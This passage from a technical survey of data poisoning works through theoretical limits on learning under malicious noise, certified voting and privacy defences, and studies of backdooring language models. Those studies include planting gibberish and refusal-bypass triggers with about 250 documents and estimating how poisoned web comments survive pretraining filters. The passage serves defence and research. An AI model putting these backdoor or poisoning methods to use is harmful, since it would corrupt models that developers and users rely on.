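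| SUSY, 80% of labels flipped | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| SUSY, strongest feature noise | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Defences that combine the devices' updates using a median or a similar statistic did no better than leaving the data unrepaired. They depend on most devices being sound, and here every device had corrupted data.

The results with 80% of labels flipped are less impressive than they look. An AUC of 0.12 means the model ranks items mostly backwards, so reversing its predictions would give 0.88 on IJCNN and, likewise, 0.78 on SUSY, which is better than joint teaching. A few trusted items would be enough to notice the reversal. The feature-noise results are stronger evidence for the method. But Han and Zhang tuned the method's settings on another 10% of the data, which was apparently uncorrupted and far larger than the set of trusted items they allowed each device.

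Joint teaching was also faster than Zhang and colleagues' 2018 method, which retrains the model at every step. On IJCNN, joint teaching took 264 seconds and the 2018 method took over 1,000. Zhang and colleagues had reported that their implementation could handle only thousands of training items.

### When the teacher is mistaken

Both repair methods assume that the trusted items are right. If the bank's manager had wrongly refused the two-year resident with 2,800, the smallest repair would have been the bad one, which refuses an applicant the clerk had rightly approved.

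In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how errors in trusted data affect other defences. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean images for comparison, but only 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors normally cut an attack's success rate to 13%, but the rate was 82% when 8 of the method's 1,000 trusted images were poisoned. People were good at spotting wrong labels but did little better than chance on poisons that alter only the image, so having them check the images isn't a reliable solution.

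A teacher can also be wrong about the learner. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, consider a learner that scores every hypothesis and multiplies a hypothesis's score by $1 - \eta$ each time an example contradicts it. The learner picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to its score, and the teacher wants the expected error to be at most $\epsilon$.

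Misjudging the starting scores does limited harm. If the teacher's estimates are between $1 - \delta_1$ and $1 + \delta_2$ times the true scores, the final error is at most

$$\epsilon\,\frac{1 + \delta_2}{1 - \delta_1}.$$

Estimates within 20% of the truth therefore make the result worse by at most a factor of 1.5. The effect of an error in the learning rate $\eta$ has no such limit, because it compounds with every example.

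Suppose there are only two hypotheses, one always right and one always wrong, with equal scores at the start, and $\eta = 0.5$. A teacher who believes that $\eta = 0.6$ and wants an error of 0.001 will stop after eight examples, when the actual error is 0.004. Two more examples would have brought it below 0.001. But if the learner starts out favouring the wrong hypothesis by about two billion to one, the same teacher stops after 31 examples, when the error is still about a half. The theorem relies on extreme cases like this one, so it doesn't show that a small misjudgement is usually disastrous.

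The main effect of knowing the correct labels of only some items is that the teacher needs more examples. In one of Devidze and colleagues' illustrations, two unusual items are enough to teach the target, but a teacher whose sample lacks them needs six.

They also simulated a learner telling moths from butterflies, with 160 images and 67 hypotheses. Teaching still worked when the starting scores were off by up to 80% or the teacher knew only half the labels, but overestimating the learning rate could leave a high error. They suggest testing the learner during teaching, since most of the harm came from stopping too early. A defender repairing their own training set has an advantage because they know how their learner works.

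### Corrupted examples in a small teaching set

Each example matters more when a lesson contains fewer of them. Si and Zhang (2026) study this in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, which looks at software that infers a program from a few inputs and outputs, as some spreadsheets do. The software should infer "return the first word" from "Ada Lovelace → Ada" and "Grace Hopper → Grace". If someone changes the second output to "Hopper", then "return the second word" fits just as many examples, and the software may choose it.

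Let $E^*$ be the clean examples, $p^*$ the intended program, and $S$ the method that infers a program. Si and Zhang define robustness by the worst change to at most $k$ examples:

$$\min_S \; \max_{\hat E:\, d(E^*, \hat E) \le k} \text{err}\big(S(\hat E),\, p^*\big).$$

Earlier work on noisy examples had mostly considered average errors, such as typing mistakes. In the worst case, the amount of corruption that can be tolerated depends on how many examples the intended program and its closest rival disagree on. If they disagree on $\mu$ examples and the attacker changes $k$ of those to the rival's outputs, the intended program fails to match $k$ examples and the rival fails to match $\mu - k$, so they tie when $k = \mu/2$. If two possible targets disagree on at most $2k$ examples, some corrupted set is within $k$ changes of both, so no deterministic method can return the right program in both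 cases.

The same argument applies to machine teaching. Two examples can teach a threshold, but not if one of the labels is wrong. If the teacher shows each example three times, a learner that minimises its mistakes still finds the right threshold after any one label changes. Tolerating $k$ changed labels this way takes $2k + 1$ copies of each example.

On eight tasks that Si and Zhang built to be fragile, changing one well-chosen output always led to a wrong program, while random typing errors did so in 10% of trials. On a public benchmark with three examples per task, one change broke 1 of 79 tasks and two changes broke all 79. With five examples per task, two changes broke none of 66 tasks and three broke all of them. The search covered only a limited number of replacement outputs, so where it found no successful attack, one may still exist.

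Si and Zhang also tested a defence that splits the examples into groups, infers a program from each group and takes a vote. In constructed tasks, it recovered the intended program every time the software ranked that program above the rival, and never when the software ranked the rival higher. On the public benchmark with three examples per task, an attacker who changed two of them controlled the majority and defeated the vote in all 79 tasks.

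Language models were no more robust when they received the examples in a prompt. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 20 test tasks with clean examples and none after an attacker altered one example. However, in these tasks only one example distinguished the intended program from its rival. After the attacker changed it, only the rival fitted every example, so the models gave the answer the prompt supported.

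## How much poisoning any learner can withstand

Si and Zhang showed that an attacker can sometimes make the same examples fit two programs equally well. No method can then tell which program the teacher meant. The same problem limits every learner, however much data or computing time it has. The limits in this section hold for all methods, but only on the data that suit the attacker best, whereas the certificates for filtered linear classifiers bounded the damage to one training method on one data set.

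### Two worlds with the same data

In 1985 Leslie Valiant described a learner whose examples each have a fixed chance $\eta$ of coming from an adversary. The adversary knows the correct classifier and how the learner works, and may supply anything at all. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for all but trivial classes, no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once

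$$\eta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

A simplified version of their proof uses only two items. A common item makes up 90% of the genuine data, and its label is known. A rare item makes up the other 10%, and is positive in world A and negative in world B. Suppose the attacker controls one example in eleven. Out of 1,100 examples, about 1,000 are genuine, 900 of them common and 100 rare. The attacker uses the other 100 to show the rare item with the wrong label, which is negative in world A and positive in world B. In both worlds, the learner sees about 900 common items, 100 rare positives and 100 rare negatives.

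The learner therefore has to treat the rare item the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them it will be wrong about that item at least half the time. When it is wrong, its error is 10%. In general, the two worlds match when the attacker's share $\eta$ equals the share of genuine rare items, $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$, which gives the formula above. An attacker with a larger share can leave the surplus examples unchanged.

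More data doesn't help at the limit, because the two mixtures are identical. Just below it, learning is possible but takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when $\eta$ is $\Delta$ below the limit, any learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension (the measure of richness also used in the limits on teaching). Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the first term.

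Random mistakes are much easier to withstand. Angluin and Laird had shown that fast learners for some classes can tolerate random label errors at any rate below 50%. But a learner that sees only positive examples withstands even less malicious error than the formula allows. For rules that require certain yes-or-no features to have given values, Kearns and Li's limit for such a learner is $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of features. With 101 features and a target error of 10%, the attacker needs to control only 0.1% of the examples.

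Learners that see both positive and negative examples can come close to the general limit. Kearns and Li showed that if $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$, a learner can reach error $\varepsilon$ by picking the classifier that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample. Unlike an SVM, this learner counts a badly misclassified point as one error, so a few extreme points have little influence on it.

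However, finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements usually takes far too long. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, asked what fast learners can withstand. Valiant's "malicious" attacker corrupts a random subset of the examples, while a "nasty" attacker sees the whole data set first and picks which examples to corrupt. If the learner must work for every distribution of items, being able to choose hardly helps the attacker. If a fast learner can learn a class with malicious noise, then a fast learner can also learn it with the same rate of nasty noise, at almost the same accuracy.

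If the distribution is fixed in advance, learners can tolerate far less nasty noise than malicious noise. For any factor $r$, Blanc and colleagues construct a class that a fast learner can learn accurately at some rate of malicious noise, but no fast learner reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at $1/r$ of that rate. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The class is artificial, and the gap shrinks to a factor of about two for learners that ignore contradictory pairs, in which the same item appears with both labels.

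### One test item, chosen in advance

These limits concern the average error across future items. A targeted attacker can do more damage with the same budget by using all of it against one item. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees the training set and the test item, then replaces up to a share $\eta$ of the examples. Error here is the chance that the attacker can make the learner wrong on a randomly drawn test item. If the class contains a perfect classifier, the best achievable error in the worst case is of order $d\eta$.

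The factor $d$ arises because the attacker sees the test item before choosing which training examples to change. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, the attacker may change 100 of them, and the data include ten rare items that each appear about 50 times. The class can label these ten items in every possible way, so the learner can't infer one item's label from the others. Whichever rare item comes up in the test, the attacker can relabel all its copies. A learner that trusts those labels is always wrong on that item, and one that ignores them is wrong half the time on average. The rare items together make up 5% of test items, so the attacker can force an error of about 2.5%. An attacker who had to choose before seeing the test item could relabel every copy of only two of the ten.

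Hanneke and colleagues match this limit, up to a constant, with a learner that splits the data into about $7\eta n$ parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. With 10,000 examples and $\eta = 0.1\%$, it trains 70 models on about 143 examples each.

1. The attacker can change 10 examples, and so at most 10 of the 70 models. In general the share is never more than a sixth.
2. If fewer than a sixth of the models would have been wrong on the test item without the attack, fewer than a third are wrong after it, and the vote is still right.
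3. The chance that a sixth or more are wrong without the attack is at most six times the average error of one model.
4. The best learner for a class of VC dimension $d$ has an average error of at most $7\eta d$ after training on $1/(7\eta)$ clean examples.

Multiplying the last two gives an upper limit of $42\,d\eta$. The proven lower limit is $d\eta/32$, capped at 1%, so the exact constant is very uncertain. The upper limit is also useless for many real problems. For linear classifiers on images of 784 pixels, $d$ is 785, and the limit is below 100% only if the attacker changes fewer than one example in 33,000, which means at most one image in a training set of 60,000.

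A vote of linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier. Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that returns a single linear classifier, with error of order $d^3\eta$.

### When no classifier is perfect

The situation changes when even the best classifier in the class makes mistakes. In the simplest example, there is only one item, and a coin toss decides its label. The learner sees 10,000 tosses and has to predict another. If the coin is fair, no learner can predict it with more than 50% accuracy.

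A learner that predicts the majority of the tosses does much worse under attack. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who can change 1% of the tosses can almost always make the majority wrong, which raises the error from 50% to about 98%. Other deterministic rules have the same weakness. As the share of heads grows, a sensible rule must switch from "tails" to "heads" at some point, and the attacker picks a coin whose bias is at that point. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to have about twice the error of the best classifier.

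*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner can avoid this by using randomness. In the coin problem, it can pick 101 of the 10,000 tosses at random and predict the majority among those. The attacker has changed 100 tosses, but on average only about one of them is in the sample. One changed toss alters the prediction only if the vote is nearly tied, so the attack raises the error from 50% to only about 58%.

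The size of the selection balances two sources of error. If the learner uses $k$ tosses, the attacker changes about $\eta k$ of them, and each has a chance of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of deciding the vote, so the attacker's influence is about $\eta\sqrt{k}$. A smaller selection reduces this influence, but the learner then misjudges slightly biased coins more often, which adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. The two errors are equal at $k = 1/\eta$, where each is about $\sqrt{\eta}$.

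No learner can do substantially better. With $\eta = 1\%$, a good learner must usually predict tails for a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, and heads for one that lands heads 60% of the time. If we go from 40% to 60% in ten steps of 2 percentage points, the learner's chance of predicting heads must rise a long way in total, so it rises by several points in at least one step. The attacker chooses a coin in the middle of that step and shifts the share of heads by 1 point in whichever direction increases the learner's error.

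For richer classes, Chornomaz and colleagues' learner picks a classifier $h$ at random, with probability proportional to

$$e^{-\beta L(h)},$$

where $L(h)$ is the share of training examples that $h$ gets wrong. Changing a share $\eta$ of the data changes each $L(h)$ by at most $\eta$, and so changes the probability of each classifier by at most a factor of $e^{2\beta\eta}$. A large $\beta$ favours accurate classifiers, while a small one gives the attacker less influence. With a well-chosen $\beta$, and a preliminary step that reduces an infinite class to a finite selection, the learner's error exceeds that of the best classifier by about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The paper proves that this is the best possible rate, and that for some fixed distributions it doesn't improve however much data the learner collects.

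If $d\eta$ is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so the attacker's contribution can be about ten times as large when no classifier is perfect. This comparison of rates ignores constant factors, though. With the constants in the proof, the upper limit is below 100% only when $d\eta$ is less than about four in a million.

#### What the attacker may see

An attacker who knew which 101 tosses the learner would pick could change nearly all of them. But Chornomaz and colleagues found that the learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret if it uses them differently.

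The learner calculates the probability $q$ that the random method would predict heads, instead of picking tosses. It then draws one number $r$ between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if $r$ is at most $q$. Suppose $q$ is 0.50 on the clean data and the attacker can lower it to 0.42. The attack works only if $r$ lies between those two values, which has an 8% chance of happening. An attacker who knows $r$ can tell whether the attack will work, but can't make it work more often. The same construction turns any randomised learner into one that does equally well when the attacker sees the random number. The construction requires the data distribution to be fixed before the learner draws $r$. If the attacker could choose the coin afterwards, the learner would be no better off than a deterministic one.

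### Correct labels only

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who tries to change the answer on one test item by adding any number of correctly labeled training examples. If the hypothesis class contains a perfect classifier, such an attack can't raise the overall error much, because a learner that fits all the data still fits the original clean sample, but every test item may still be vulnerable to an attack aimed at it.

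Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1, all of them negative, and the learner labels the longest interval without negative examples as positive. An attacker can make it misclassify 0.37 by adding correctly labelled negative examples elsewhere until the gap around 0.37 is the longest. This works for any number that isn't in the training set. A learner that labels only the shortest interval containing all the positive examples as positive is immune here, because without positive examples it labels every number negative.

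For linear classifiers with two or more features, no learner is safe on every distribution. Blum and colleagues prove this with another pair of indistinguishable worlds. In the first world, in three dimensions, the genuine examples are all positive and lie on a circle on a sphere. The attacker adds negative examples along a second circle that touches the first at the test item. In the other world, the genuine data lie on the second circle and the attacker's lie on the first. All the labels are correct in both worlds, but the test item should be positive in the first and negative in the second.

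The construction requires items exactly on the boundary. If all genuine items keep some distance from it, robust learning becomes possible, but the number of examples required can grow exponentially with the number of features. An SVM can be vulnerable even to a single added example. By Blum and colleagues' formula, keeping the share of attackable items down to 1% can take at least 60 examples with 784 features, but over a million with 2,048. Shafahi and colleagues' single-image attack on dogs and fish is consistent with this, since their classifier had 2,048 features and fewer than 2,000 training images, although the formula applies to a specially constructed distribution.

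If the attacker can add at most $t$ examples, a learner that splits the data into $10t+1$ parts and takes a vote needs roughly $dt/\varepsilon$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to keep the attackable share below $\varepsilon$. For some classes, no learner can do this with substantially fewer. The share of poison $\eta$ is $t$ divided by the number of examples, so this is again an error of order $d\eta$. Having to use correct labels therefore hardly weakens a targeted attacker in the worst case.

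### Counting votes

Splitting the data and voting is also a practical defence, and it gives a guarantee for each prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed hash function to assign each training item to a part. An item's part depends only on that item, so inserting or removing one item affects one part and therefore at most one model.

Suppose 101 models vote on an image, and 70 say "7" while 31 say "1". Each inserted or removed item can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After 19 such changes the result is 51 to 50, and "7" still wins. A twentieth change could reverse it. The prediction is therefore certified against 19 insertions or removals. Altering an existing item counts as a removal plus an insertion, since the altered item may land in a different part, so the same vote withstands nine alterations. (Hanneke and colleagues' version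 of the certificate is slightly more cautious and gives 18 for the same vote, but there an alteration affects only one part.)

This requires only a count, whereas Gupta and colleagues proved that finding the smallest successful set of label flips against a single linear classifier is NP-complete. The count is pessimistic because it assumes that one poisoned item is always enough to switch a model's vote. It certifies that the prediction won't change, but not that the prediction is correct.

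Levine and Feizi could certify at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. The difference reflects the defence's main drawback, a loss of accuracy. With 101 models, each is trained on about 1% of the data. If a learner's error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, as in the theory for problems where a perfect classifier exists, each model makes about 101 times as many mistakes as one trained on everything. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy when the models make different mistakes, but not when they all misclassify the same image. Splitting the data into more parts adds votes that the attacker must change, but it also makes each model less accurate and the votes closer. If the attacker can only flip labels, the loss is smaller, because each model can learn from all the images without their labels and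 use only the labels in its own part.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of $N$ examples can withstand at most about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor, whatever the defence. A task that takes 1,000 examples to learn could therefore withstand about 50 poisoned examples among 50,000. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data comes close to this limit, because the data can be divided into 50 parts that are each just large enough to learn from.

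The two proven rates for targeted attacks fit the conjecture well. Without an attacker, the best error from $n$ examples is about $d/n$ if the class contains a perfect classifier, and about $\sqrt{d/n}$ above the best classifier's error if it doesn't. Replacing $n$ with $1/\eta$ gives the proven rates, $d\eta$ and $\sqrt{d\eta}$. In the worst case, a learner facing 1% targeted poison can do about as well as one with only 100 clean examples, however large its training set is. The conjecture goes further than these theorems because it concerns each particular task, including easy ones that take few examples to learn.

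### Privacy as protection

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can infer about a single training example from the model, and therefore also limits the effect of a single poisoned example. In its basic form, it requires that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\kappa}$, where a smaller $\kappa$ means more privacy. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed that private learners therefore resist attackers who can poison only a few items.

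The bound follows by applying the definition repeatedly. If the learner would get a test item wrong with probability $p$ on clean data, then after $t$ changes the probability is at most

$$e^{\kappa t}\, p.$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $p = 1\%$, ten poisoned items can raise the chance of a mistake to at most 2.7%, and twenty to 7.4%. With forty the limit is 55%, and with 47 or more there is no guarantee. The bound weakens exponentially because each further item can multiply the increase the earlier ones may have caused. Unlike a vote count, the bound covers every possible outcome, so it also applies to attackers who want a particular model or a high overall error.

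A smaller $\kappa$ extends the protection but requires more randomness in training, which lowers accuracy. Geiping and colleagues found this drop in accuracy when they tried private training as a defense against gradient matching.

Chornomaz and colleagues choose a classifier at random, using a standard tool of differential privacy. Their method can withstand poisoning of a fixed share of the training set because its $\kappa$ is $2\beta/n$ for $n$ training examples, so each example has less influence as the training set grows. If $\kappa$ stays fixed, the bound protects against only about $1/\kappa$ poisoned examples, however large the training set is.

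## Poisoned text in language-model pretraining

Most of the limits in the previous section cap the share of the training data that an attacker may control. If an attack's success depends on that share, large language models should be hard to poison, because their pretraining uses so much text. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who needed to control 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set would have to supply 260 million tokens, about the length of 2,000 novels, and more if the training set grew. But if a fixed amount of poison is enough, a larger training set gives no protection, and it draws on more sources that an attacker might reach.

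### The same 250 documents for small and large models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, compared the two possibilities directly. They pretrained models of four sizes from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

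They measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. Text with a perplexity of 50 is as unpredictable as if each token were picked from 50 equally likely ones. If the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The rises in the table are approximate and come from a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

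| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The share of poison was about 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the attack was no weaker. If anything, it had the least effect on the smallest model. With 500 documents, all four models showed rises of roughly 355 to 460.

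This comparison varies both model size and the amount of clean text, since the larger models were trained on more of it. The extra clean text may have diluted the poison, while the larger models compensated because they tend to learn more from each example. For a model of fixed size, the amount of clean text varied only fourfold, from half to double the usual amount. In those runs, the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had seen.

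Smaller experiments separate the two factors better. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family and continued its pretraining with 0.1% to 5% poison. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than their share. In another test, they poisoned Pythia at three stages, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text (a batch is the group of examples used for one update of the model). About four batches of poison were enough at each stage.

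The model did need more poisoned examples when they made up a large part of each batch. The researchers suspect that it has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that packing many examples into one update wastes some of them.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. A formula fitted to the results gives the success rate as

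$$0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. For any given success rate, a hundredfold increase in $n$ adds only three or four to $\beta$. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same range. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples achieved a success rate above 80%, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

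The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. Lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate (the step size) from 16 to 1 on the provider's scale raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 documents likewise applies to one simple behaviour and one way of training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

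### General quality and the share of poison

The backdoor hardly affected Pythia's general quality: the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard tests. Measuring general quality is therefore a different experiment, and Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, carried it out. They pretrained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text with various shares of poison, either random characters or sudden switches to French. They then compared each model with a clean one of the same size and training length. Their poisoned examples also contained a trigger, but they scored the models only on clean text. The outcome was the relative rise in perplexity,

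$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1.$$

The results roughly followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. This is surprising because standard theory predicts an exponent of exactly 2.

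Suppose the learner minimises a mixture of two losses, $(1-\varepsilon)L_P + \varepsilon L_Q$, where $L_P$ is the loss on clean data and $L_Q$ the loss on poison. Let $\theta_0$ be the best model for the clean data, $g$ the slope of the poison's loss there, and $H$ the curvature of the clean loss. By the same implicit formula that Mei and Zhu's attacker used, a little poison moves the model by about

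$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g.$$

The distance is proportional to $\varepsilon$. But $\theta_0$ lies at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is flat, so a small step in any direction raises the clean loss only by the square of the step's length. With $G$ for the curvature of the loss on clean test data, the damage is

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} G H^{-1} g.$$

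Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, with a clean loss of $w^2/2$ and a poison loss of $(w-1)^2/2$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data is poisoned, the average loss is lowest at $w = \varepsilon$, where the clean loss is $\varepsilon^2/2$. Doubling the poison from 1% to 2% therefore quadruples the damage, from 0.00005 to 0.0002. If the amount of poison stays fixed and the clean data grow tenfold, the damage falls about a hundredfold, so a large training set would be excellent protection against this kind of harm.

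The proof requires the losses to be smooth and the clean model to be at a minimum of the loss. If training stops early, the gradient may not be zero, and the damage then includes a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. Smoothness still allows only whole-number powers of $\varepsilon$, so Halder and colleagues looked for something that violates smoothness.

#### Rare examples and training time

Their proposed cause is data with heavy tails, meaning that a few rare, extreme examples contain much of the useful information. Imagine a learner that caps the influence of any one example at a level $\tau$. A low cap throws away useful clean information, while a high cap lets poison pull harder. If the first error shrinks like $\tau^{-\beta}$ and the second grows like $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$, they balance at a cap that depends on $\varepsilon$, and the damage becomes proportional to

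$$\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

With $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the exponent is 1. Cutting the share of poison from 1% to 0.01% would then reduce the damage by a factor of 100, instead of 10,000 under the quadratic law.

Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression model of this kind exactly and found that the exponent also depends on the amount of clean data per feature. For one choice of tail, the exponent is 1 when every feature has many clean examples but only 1/2 when each has just a few. In the second case, the same hundredfold cut in poison reduces the damage only tenfold. When a feature has few clean examples, they can't easily outweigh a poisoned one, so $\varepsilon$ determines how many features are poisoned but has little effect on the damage to each.

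They suggest that training time acts as the cap in language models. Training converges first along directions where the loss curves steeply, and much later along flat ones. In a longer run, the model learns more of the clean information in the flat directions, but the poison also has more time to push the model along them. Measurements on a 168-million-parameter model support the assumption that many directions are nearly flat.

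The link to real training is still a hypothesis. At any fixed training time, the researchers' formula for the damage is the sum of a part proportional to $\varepsilon$ and a part proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Over a limited range, this sum can look like a single power of $\varepsilon$ with an exponent between 1 and 2. The formula gives a true fractional power only if training gets longer as the share of poison shrinks, and the researchers assume that their runs were close to the right length. The sum could also produce the exponents above 1 that they report in larger models, but if both parts are harmful, it couldn't produce the exponents below 1 that they report in smaller ones. They acknowledge that the behaviour at very small shares needs more experiments.

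The two studies are compatible. Souly and colleagues measured what a model does after one phrase, while Halder and colleagues measured how well it predicts ordinary text. At a poison share of 0.00016%, even damage proportional to $\varepsilon$ would probably be too small to notice. Halder and colleagues' runs also don't rule out that damage depends on the amount of poison, because the share and the amount rise together when training length is fixed.

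### Why a trigger might escape dilution

The difference probably arises because the trigger does not appear in the clean data. Suppose a model counted what follows each phrase. If a phrase occurs a million times in the clean text, 250 poisoned uses are about 0.025% of its examples. If it never occurs there, the same 250 uses are all of its examples, and doubling the clean text does not change that. Similarly, the attacker in Kearns and Li's two-item example had to match the number of genuine rare items, which is zero for a trigger. On this explanation, the attack's success would depend on the poisoned share of the examples that resemble the prompt, rather than the poisoned share of the whole training set.

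This is an inference from the two studies, and neither establishes it. It fits the use of triggers that hardly ever occur in ordinary text. The nearest thing to theoretical support is Halder and colleagues' result for features with few clean examples.

But this can't be the full explanation, because a hundred poisoned documents were also the only examples of the trigger, and they weren't enough. A language model uses the same parameters for all text, so clean examples can weaken a backdoor without containing its trigger. In the Pythia experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the backdoor's success rate. When the researchers trained the model to answer German questions in English, the success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples were enough to reduce the success rate to below 30%.

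A more direct test would use triggers that occur in clean text at different frequencies. If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should rise with the number of times the trigger appears in clean text.

### Does the poison reach the training set?

All these experiments start with the poison already in the training data. Anthropic argues that getting it there was always the attacker's main difficulty, more than the exact number of documents.

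The best-known early evidence that outsiders could poison pretraining data comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, by Carlini and colleagues (2023). Souly and colleagues report its estimate that an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites another of the paper's results, that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, would have cost about $60. But Wikipedia makes up only a small part of newer collections, accounting for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The Wikipedia estimate also doesn't account for the filters that developers now apply to text from the rest of the web.

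Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed simulated public comments through those filters. They used saved copies of web pages and didn't post anything on real sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has public comments | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
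| The page passes the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The filters remove most pages. Only 28.8% pass the format rules, 40.4% of those pass the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder pass the quality filter, which leaves about 5.5%. Replacing real comments with simulated poison made little difference, since 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed all the filters. The filters evaluate whole pages, so they don't separate a comment from the article above it.

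Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That comparison assumes an attacker who reaches every page with comments, which is impossible in practice. But the overall figure is low partly because it includes all the pages without comments. About 4% of the simulated comments on pages that do have them got through.

The estimate may also be too high, because Graf and colleagues looked only for signs of a comment section and couldn't see whether a site blocks automated posts. It is based only on the filtering procedure for Dolma 3, and companies with private procedures may filter more or less strictly. The researchers also examined advertisements, which had practically no chance of getting into the training data because the saved copies of the pages didn't include the ads' text.

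Graf and colleagues combine the 0.13% with the figure of 250 documents, although the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and the simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words. The kind of poison also matters, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written in ordinary language.

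### What remains after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues also trained models to test whether this kind of poison has any effect. The poison had no trigger and favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models on about 40 tokens per parameter, then instruction-tuned them, that is, fine-tuned them on clean examples of requests and good answers. The table shows how many percentage points more often each poisoned model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did.

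| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

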